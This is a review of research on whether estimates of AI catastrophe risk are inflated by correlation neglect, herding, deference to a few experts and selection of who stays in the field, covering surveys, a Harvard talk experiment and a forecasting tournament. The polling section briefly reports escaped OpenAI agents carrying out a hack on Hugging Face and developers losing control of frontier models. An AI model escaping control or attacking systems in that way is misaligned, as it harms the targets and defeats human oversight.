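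In later data from the same project, with 47 people in each group, Enke and Zimmermann scored errors from 0 (correcting fully for the overlap) to 1 (not correcting at all). The median was 0.68 among people who saw overlapping reports. Tripling the possible payment barely changed it, to 0.65, and people did not improve over the ten rounds. A statistical model with two types of people put about 17% of participants in a group that corrected almost completely, while the rest hardly corrected at all. But in a simpler version of the task, the median error was zero, and in the version published in 2019, pointing people to the overlap also had large effects. So most participants seem to have been able to do the arithmetic but didn't notice that they needed to. That is more encouraging than the experiments on the illusory truth effect, where warnings helped only partly. However, these participants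 could see exactly where the overlap was, and someone reading ten posts about AI usually can't.

Enke and Zimmermann also ran a more natural version of the experiment. Participants estimated Germany's 2012 economic growth from two newspaper articles reporting forecasts by different research institutes. One forecast partly depended on the other, and participants again gave the shared information too much weight.

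Correlation neglect pulls estimates towards the shared source, whether that raises or lowers them. In the round described above, the true number was 10, so the mistake brought people closer to it. Over many rounds the errors average out, but in each round people swing too far up or down. Correlation neglect will therefore inflate p(doom) among people whose shared sources are alarming, and deflate it among people whose colleagues all repeat the same dismissal.

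Getting more information from the same circle makes the problem worse, since the expected error grows with the number of overlapping reports. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Levy and colleagues that a persuader who sends enough suitably correlated messages can lead a listener who ignores the correlation to almost any belief. Correlated messages may also mislead people without a persuader. Groups often come out of a discussion with more extreme views than their members held on average beforehand, and Enke and Zimmermann suggest correlation neglect as one explanation. If everyone in a reading group has read the same worrying essay, each can mistake the others' worry for confirmation.

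There is also evidence that people give others' judgments too little weight. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), 600 people guessed which of two states was true. They could work out the answer with certainty by counting coloured balls on a screen. A second set of participants saw guesses like these and could combine them with their own counting. At every level of payment, they underestimated how accurate the first set had been.

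These two errors can occur together. Suppose the reader who started at 2% trusts each warning too little, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5, but treats all ten as independent. She ends at 11%. That is nearly three times what it should be if the correlation is 0.5, but about a fifth of what it should be if the warnings are independent. Without knowing how much the warnings overlap, we can't tell whether she has overreacted or underreacted.

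### How connections turn into influence

People in a community can hear the same opinion by several routes and over many years. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled mathematically what happens when people don't allow for this repetition, a failure they call persuasion bias. Everyone in the model starts with some private information. In each round, people average their own opinion with those of the people they listen to, as if everything they heard were new. A person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are, as well as on how good their information is.

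*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the model on groups of four. Each member received a private clue about a hidden number, and the group then exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds. All the clues were equally good, so the best final estimate would give each a weight of 25%. In one network, the first person's estimates went to all three of the others, the second person's went to only one, and the third and fourth each reached two. The model predicts final weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. The fourth person's predicted weight is nearly twice the third's because one of the fourth person's two listeners is the first person, whose estimates go to everyone else.

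The groups moved towards these lopsided weights and came close to them after some practice. In a network where everyone had two neighbours, the groups moved towards equal weights, again as the model predicts. An earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues had found instead that the most influential people were those who listened to many others. But when Brandts and colleagues repeated the test on that study's network, their results fitted the original model. Still, this evidence comes from a small number of experiments on groups of four.

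To see how such weights could affect p(doom), suppose three members of a group privately estimate 2% and one estimates 20%. Equal weights would give 6.5%. The group instead settles on 8.9% if the worried member is the one everybody hears, and on 3.3% if it is the one with a single listener. Many of the best-connected people in AI safety are famous for their warnings, so this effect probably raises estimates in that field. It would lower them in a company whose managers are optimists.

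DeMarzo and colleagues also found that opinions on many separate issues come to line up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics. If that happens with AI, people who expect rapid progress will also tend to expect alignment to be hard and governments to respond badly, even where these questions are mostly unrelated. A newcomer might then count agreement on all three as three separate reasons to worry, when it partly reflects who talks to whom.

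### Deferring to the same few people

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, raised this concern about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive (AI timelines). Clarke suspected that few people who quote a date have formed their own view. People may be treating each other's dates as independent when they all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) probably had the same problem and asked people to name whoever they were relying on.

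In a comment under the post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach some particular threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Gaensbauer spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It was a mistake to count the dozen opinions separately, since they all rested on his. But Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so it would also have been a mistake to dismiss the claim because everyone had got it from him.

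People can get into this position without anyone being careless. Suppose an urn holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball in secret, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. The first draws red and says "red", and so does the second. The third draws blue, but can infer from the earlier guesses that two people drew red, so the best guess is still "red". The same reasoning leads everyone afterwards to say "red" whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people may end up agreeing because of two draws, and a cascade that starts this way is wrong one time in five. If they had announced the colours they drew instead of their conclusions, they would almost certainly have identified the right urn. Another comment on Clarke's post quotes Anderson and Holt, who reported in 1998 that such cascades develop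 consistently in the laboratory, including wrong ones that later evidence does not break.

A cascade inflates estimates only when people misunderstand it. People later in the line who understand it know that the earlier guesses reflect only two draws, so they stay moderately confident. A listener who mistakes a hundred guesses for a hundred draws becomes nearly certain, which Eyster and Rabin call naive herding. P(doom) is less prone to full cascades than a choice between two colours, because someone with doubts can say 7% instead of 10%. But people tend to give round numbers, which hide small differences in what they know.

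Along with the post, Clarke launched a survey of whom people defer to on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in AI safety belong to it. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report that forecasts AI progress by comparing computing power with estimates drawn from biology. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

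The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, around the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who defers to all three therefore has less evidence than three independent views would provide. However, "myself" was also a popular answer, which is some evidence that not everybody just copies a handful of experts.

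It's hard to say how much that answer means. One respondent might count half an hour with Cotra's report as forming their own view, while another would call it deference. Some may also have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds good. In the comments on Clarke's post, Emrik argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a timeline, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the expert. Clarke admitted to often doing this. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of the forums. And the survey was about timelines and took place a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whom people now rely on for p(doom).

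### Who stays in the conversation

A field can be full of worried people even if nobody in it has been influenced by anyone else. Suppose many people read about AI risk for the first time and form an honest estimate of it. Suppose also that, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), their estimates average −4, or a probability of 1.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of the estimates then fall between 0.4% and 7.6%. If only the most worried tenth of readers stay in the field, their average is about −1.4, or 20%, and even the least worried of them is at 11%.

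No one in this example has changed their mind, so none of the 20% is inflation. But a newcomer who asks people in the field for their p(doom) will hear figures around 20% and may think careful study led people to those figures, when they started with them. If the newcomer moves up to 20% for that reason, the newcomer's estimate is inflated.

The example assumes that first impressions differ only by chance, which is probably too harsh. Some people worry more because they understand something that others have missed. Nobody knows how much of the variation comes from real knowledge, but if half of it did, what those who stayed know would justify an average estimate of about 6%, well below their 20% but more than three times the typical reader's figure.

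The economist Philip Trammell described a version of this filter in an essay that Noosphere89 reposted on LessWrong as *but have they engaged with the arguments*. Someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How convincing the arguments seem depends on their true strength plus some random error. People who aren't convinced leave, and the rest hear replies to their objections and then another round. After a few rounds, most of those who know the arguments well believe the claim, but only because the others have left. If people chosen at random had to hear the whole case, most might reject it.

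Trammell pointed out that this can leave believers feeling very secure. Take an argument with five steps, each of which 80% of people accept. If people judge the steps independently, only 33% accept all five. Yet whichever step a sceptic rejects, four out of five listeners accept it. A believer can truthfully say that most people who know the arguments agree with the conclusion, and that most people reject each sceptic's particular objection, even though two thirds of the original audience rejected the argument. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the LessWrong version, thought this could happen even if people don't go through the steps in sequence. They could engage with all the arguments at different rates and lose patience with the whole subject.

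A newcomer could in principle correct for the missing people, but experiments suggest that many wouldn't. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) gave each participant and five computer players a number between 50 and 150. The participant had to estimate an average from these numbers. Players were grouped by whether their number was above or below 100, and participants mostly saw the numbers in their own group. One participant, whose own number was 130, saw three other players' numbers, 130, 150 and 110, and knew that the remaining two must be low. The four known numbers average 130. Filling in the two missing ones with 70, the average of the possible low numbers, brings the estimate down to 110. Some participants made this correction fully, but many ignored the missing players and gave exactly the average of the numbers they knew.

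Most participants could do the calculation when Enke asked for it directly, and most corrected fully for the missing numbers when prompted to think about the players they couldn't see. Showing participants that others with the same information disagreed had almost no effect, because those who had made the error were fairly confident in their reasoning. People in AI safety may therefore gain less from running into sceptics online than from asking who has left the conversation. But Enke's participants knew the rule that determined which numbers were hidden, and there is no list of the people who read one essay on AI risk and never came back.

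Some critics within effective altruism think the filter reinforces itself because people who feel the danger strongly join the field, become senior and decide which research to fund, and their decisions attract more people like them. Others reply that this describes one part of AI safety, and that researchers outside effective altruism are more cautious and worry about several other problems too. AI companies may filter in the opposite direction. People who think the risk is very high may refuse to work at one, or leave as Coxon did, while those who stay have commercial reasons to state low numbers.

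### Which arguments get made

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In January 2023, Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for danger, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety and quotes a casual discussion among its members, one of whom compares the situation to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. Far more people defend the faith full-time than attack it full-time, so its defenders can answer every common objection and feel that they are winning on the merits.

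This can mislead even someone who weighs every argument perfectly. Suppose there are ten sound and independent arguments for the danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten equally strong ones against it. They cancel out, so a person who starts with an estimate of 2% should stay there. But if people have found eight of the arguments for the danger and only three of those against it, the person ends at 13%. The mistake is to treat the arguments found so far as a fair sample of all that exist.

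Perhaps nobody has worked out the missing arguments. In the Samotsvety discussion, a forecaster suggests that someone who puts the chance of AI doom below one in a million will move on to something else rather than spend years as a dissident. Neuroscientists, engineers and policy experts may all "bounce off" like this. If pressed for their reasons, they will probably give weak ones that people in the field can answer. Their case might be much stronger if they had spent as long on the question as the other side.

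Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works, often become more worried about AI. Sempere suspects that leaders there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational position, which gives newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. Removing people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt a group's unusual beliefs, whether or not they are true. Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, who said after leaving that one aim, usually hidden, was to scare participants about AI.

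That is one former insider's account, and the remark about moving is an impression without figures to support it. People who move to the Bay Area also meet researchers who build frontier models, and may learn things that outsiders don't know. Or they may have moved because they were already becoming more worried. Comparing them with people who planned to move but couldn't would help separate these explanations.

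Sempere's own estimate was still around 10%. In the essay, Sempere mainly criticizes figures such as 80% or 96%, and explicitly calls the risk important. Selection of arguments is a reason to distrust near-certainty, because a person who is almost sure assumes that no good counterargument remains undiscovered. It is a weaker reason to distrust an estimate that already leaves plenty of room for one.

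We would also expect a lopsided debate if the danger were real. Far more biologists defend evolution than attack it, as a Samotsvety forecaster points out, and their side has the better answers because it is right. If most people who write about AI risk would be worried whether or not the danger were real, the imbalance is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. The Samotsvety discussion suggests looking instead at whether better-informed people in general move towards one side. The most useful people to ask would be those who studied the question for some reason other than already being worried about it.

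Defenders of the field reply that its members publish doubts about their own arguments, and that the debate is old enough for both sides to have found most of the arguments available. Putting ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry, they say, matters less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, and anyone can read the arguments and judge them. Sempere's supporters answer that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has promoted concern about AI for years, that no comparable organisation argues the other side, and that an occasional post against extreme pessimism doesn't balance this. The defenders' point about diminishing returns is strong for arguments that depend only on abstract reasoning. It is weaker for arguments about how AI systems behave, because new systems keep giving both sides something new to discover.

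Some strong arguments for danger may also be missing from public debate. If someone worked out a fast route to a dangerous AI system, the details would be a strong reason to expect disaster soon, and a responsible person would keep them private. The published arguments would then make the risk look too small. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check how many such arguments exist or whether they would survive criticism. There could also be private reasons for optimism, such as a safety method that a company keeps secret for commercial advantage.

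All this leaves outsiders unsure how much to discount what they hear. One Effective Altruism Forum user found the arguments of worried experts persuasive and settled on a middling probability, then lowered it to about 5% because of possible selection effects. The user also warned that if listeners routinely discount experts' numbers, experts who want to be heard have a reason to state higher ones.

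## Do people who hear more about AI risk give higher estimates?

If hearing about AI catastrophe raises people's estimates of it, those who have heard more should give higher estimates. Researchers have tested this by polling an audience before and after a talk, by comparing experts who know the arguments with experts who don't, and by randomly assigning what people read. The results are mixed. Where exposure and worry go together, it is usually unclear whether people worry because they heard a claim repeated, because they learned something, or because they were already worried.

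### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared an audience's estimates of existential risk from AI before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13.

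Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the bands' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because it moves a whole band at a time. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

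How much people's estimates changed depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
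| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts become less worried. The rest of the pattern looks like learning, since people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. But repetition alone could produce the same pattern. In Hassan and Barber's trivia experiments, the first few exposures also produced most of the increase in how true the statements seemed.

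The answers from before the talk are more informative. People who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a little, though they should have given higher ones if years of exposure inflate p(doom). After the talk, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimate). Perhaps earlier exposure never raised the experienced group's estimates, or it did and the increase wore off or later counterarguments cancelled it.

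This is real evidence against inflated estimates, but the audience was unusual. A newcomer who attends an evening talk with that title is probably more worried than most newcomers, and this could hide a difference that exists among people in general. The size of the estimates suggests how unusual the audience was. When another team asked 1,321 AI researchers almost the same question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument might have changed what people counted as "a great deal".

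The rise during the evening has other possible explanations. There was no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk about something else. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Both authors took part in the event, one as the person trying to persuade the audience. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they weren't convinced, the results from the 89 who remained would overstate the effect. The data were 3,734 times as probable under the observed mix of rises and falls as they would be if both were equally likely, which is strong evidence against pure chance, but politeness would produce a ratio like that too.

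The share of people who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most. Those whose estimates went up tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their minds. But confidence could also rise just because the claim had become more familiar.

### What experts have read

AI experts differ widely in how much they know about AI safety, so comparing them avoids relying on who attends a talk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated how well they knew several AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the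 same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the link was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. These results measure agreement with statements on a five-point scale, so they don't show how many percentage points p(doom) differs by between people who know the literature and people who don't.

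A few safety researchers may account for much of the pattern. They made up only 9% of respondents, but they know their field's vocabulary and strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average agreement with that claim was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether familiarity still goes with worry.

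A much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, found a similar link. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, often called the AI Impacts survey after the group that ran it, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Assuming that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave the probability that the long-run result will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% and the mean 9%. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities. Grace and colleagues found this notable because these respondents' greater practice in reasoning about unlikely events might have led them to give lower numbers.

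Thinking about a risk is different from hearing about it, though, since someone can think hard about one essay or hear many warnings and hardly think about them. So this result fits people learning about the risk at least as well as it fits exposure inflating their estimates. Seniority made little difference to the answers, which suggests that spending more years around AI research doesn't raise p(doom) much, but many senior researchers may have heard very little about extinction in those years.

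### Learning, inflation or earlier worry

Field favours the first of these explanations, and suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. On this view, people who read the arguments find them fairly good and raise their estimates. But the data would look the same if people saw the term "instrumental convergence" in essay after essay and came to accept the idea without checking it. They would also look the same if worried people sought out the literature and, as the earlier discussion of selection suggests, stayed in the field.

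If knowledge of AI safety explains why some experts worry, knowledge of how current systems work might equally explain why others don't. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side can therefore attribute the other's view to ignorance, and a correlation between knowledge and worry doesn't show which is right.

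What people learn when they hear more about AI risk also matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many well-known AI researchers and executives. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the present state of the technology but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure.

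A regular listener would therefore pick up few disputed facts that are easy to look up, and many predictions and causal stories that are hard to check. Even the listener would find it hard to tell whether their estimate rose because they had learned something or because exposure had inflated it. However, Koçak and colleagues counted 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk on the podcast, along with 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral ones. People who hear a lot about AI risk may also hear a lot of reassurance, and a study that measures only how much they have heard will miss this.

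Following the same people for several years would help distinguish these explanations. If worry leads people to read about AI risk, their estimates should predict how much they later read. If people raise their estimates because they are learning, they should be able to explain the arguments and the best replies to them. If repetition inflates estimates, people who have heard the arguments more often should give higher estimates than others who know them equally well. Field questioned people only once, and Grace and colleagues compared different samples from different years, so neither survey provides the data for these tests.

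### When chance decides who reads what

Random assignment controls for earlier worry by making worried people about equally common in every group. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind, in which each expert read one of four passages. Three of them were a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning by the technologist Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

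Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the magazine article. One reader complained of dramatic storytelling without evidence, and another objected to extending trends on a graph into the future. This fits the Harvard result, where none of the self-described experts raised their estimates. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if they were evenly spread, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment makes it unlikely that a few minutes of reading greatly changes experts' views, but it provides little evidence about smaller shifts or longer exposure.

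Members of the public seem easier to influence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it already causes, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained greater.

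This is closer to a test of salience than the Harvard talk was, because a headline has little room for argument. It still doesn't test repetition, because some readers may have learned something new from the headlines. Concern can also rise while the estimated probability stays the same, as Mahida and Obrecht's study of energy-drink warnings suggested.

### Opinion as coverage grew

AI researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes fell or held steady as public attention to AI grew. Between mid-2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters about AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. The mean probability that researchers gave to such outcomes fell from 14% to 9% over that period, according to Grace and colleagues, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

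This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more talk always means higher estimates, especially since researchers now expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than in the earlier survey. Attention may still have had an effect, because the two surveys used different samples and the mean might have fallen further without the publicity. Researchers also became slightly less likely to predict extremely good outcomes, so they may have moved away from extremes in general.

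In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that the extreme promises and threats in public debate largely didn't reflect researchers' opinions. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks.

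If people most easily thought of whatever they heard about most, extinction should have featured more prominently in the answers. But a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about something already happening. The answers are also old for this field, since they predate the first reasoning models and the incidents of 2026.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. These results don't establish a sharp rise in fear, because the surveys asked different questions. A preference for slowing down also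 doesn't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might think that is more than enough reason to slow down, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose slowing down because a rival country would carry on.

Polls of the American public have the same problem. In a July 2023 YouGov poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared about a week after Coxon's resignation. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported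 that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

| Date | Statement | Share who agreed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% | Kestin and Soares |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
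| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Ortutay and Sanders |

The ten-point rise between the second and third rows, over eleven months, may reflect a difference in wording rather than a change in opinion. The earlier poll was about what is likely, while the later one, at least according to its headline, was about what could happen. More people should agree that something could happen than that it probably will. The 2025 poll does show that a majority already called the destruction of humanity likely well before the resignation, the press coverage and Perrigo's (2026) *Time* cover story about it, *The AI Tipping Point*.

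Several news outlets can report the same poll. On the same day as the Common Dreams article, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll with a similar result. All three articles may describe the same poll, in which case someone who read them all saw only one result.

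Even if polls repeated identical questions, the results would be hard to interpret, because coverage grows after incidents, and a poll can't separate the effect of an incident from the effect of the coverage that follows. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) connects the September warnings with the Hugging Face hack. Escaped OpenAI agents carried out that hack, and OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models as a result.

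The results of specialist surveys also depend on when they are taken. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of people who work in national security, which closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that these incidents would have influenced the results. We'd therefore expect a later survey to show more worry, whether or not hearing about AI catastrophe often inflates estimates.

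### Repeating a claim without adding to it

None of these studies varied how often people heard one claim about AI while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by adapting the trivia studies. Several thousand people who don't follow the debate would first read the same short warning about AI, with its source and main argument, so that the claim would no longer be new to them. Researchers would then randomly assign what each person saw over the next month.

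| Group | What it sees | What a change in estimates would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Articles about AI that don't mention danger | An effect of outside news, or of thinking about AI |
| Labelled repeats | The same warning 1, 3, 9 or 27 more times, each marked as the original statement | Inflation |
| Unlabelled repeats | The same warning equally often, without the label | Inflation, perhaps with people mistaking repeats for new sources |
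| New arguments | A different argument for the danger each time | Learning, perhaps with some inflation |
| Repeated reassurance | One reassuring claim, repeated and labelled in the same way | If estimates fall, the same bias in the other direction |

Readers who keep seeing a warning may reasonably infer that more people have come to believe it. Labeling every copy as the same statement removes that reason to raise their estimates. If participants' estimates still rose more than the comparison group's, repetition would be the likely cause. Real events during the month would affect every group, so they would not distort the comparison.

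A week after the last message, a researcher with no visible connection to the first part would ask participants for the probability that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The delay and apparent change of subject would reduce the pressure to give the expected answer. Participants would rate their worry separately, because it can grow even if their estimates don't. They would also estimate the probability of related events the warning didn't mention, such as a government shutting down an AI company after an accident. If those estimates moved too, participants would have absorbed the claim rather than just found it familiar. Mikell and Powell used the same logic.

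The experiment would have to be large. If people's estimates, in log-odds, have a standard deviation of 2, the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10% would require about 110 people per group. A rise from 5% to 6% would require nearly 1,700 per group. Also asking participants for an estimate at the start would reduce these numbers, but it might lead them to stick to their first answer, so only half should be asked.

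Researchers could study longer exposure by following applicants to AI safety fellowships and comparing those who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should start with similar levels of worry, but one would spend months hearing about AI risk. A gap between their later estimates would reflect the combined effects of learning, repetition and the influence of colleagues. If the first experiment had shown that repetition alone does very little, most of that gap would have to come from learning and colleagues.

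## Do forecasting tournaments show that worried experts are too high?

People who answer a survey usually give a number within minutes and lose nothing if it's wrong. In a forecasting tournament, participants explain their numbers, argue with people who disagree and can win money for doing well. The largest tournament about human extinction brought experts together with superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The superforecasters thought AI far less likely to wipe out humanity than the AI experts did. The experts may have talked each other into high numbers, and the tournament and its follow-ups offer some ways to check whether they did.

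### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. Karger, one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations,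 and the winners received cash.

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. AI extinction meant that AI would kill everyone or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. AI catastrophe meant that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who worked on the project, reports these median forecasts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
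| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, but only eight times as high by 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, it is less than six times as high. The two groups' estimates are therefore closer, in relative terms, for the later date and for the less severe disaster.

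At least one group must be badly wrong about 2100, but the gap doesn't show which. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between them, because both could be too high or too low. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, and its conclusions about whether faster science is worth the dangers depend heavily on which group's estimates it uses.

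Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Superforecasters shared teams with worried experts, read their arguments and could win money for engaging well, yet their median estimate stayed below 1%. This is some evidence against inflation, because if being around worried people were enough to raise an estimate, theirs should have gone up.

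But participants may have had less contact with each other than "four months" suggests. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by then. That participant's teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls to get to the bottom of disagreements. A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. And people on mixed teams heard reassurance as well as warnings, so the effects could have cancelled out.

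### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about 2024

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found a pattern that looks more like inflation. The participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

These participants stood out only on questions that would not be settled soon. If they understood AI better than everyone else, we might expect them to stand out on questions about the next two years as well. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassment. An estimate of extinction by 2100 could then drift upwards for years without the regular correction that a forecast of next year's test scores would get.

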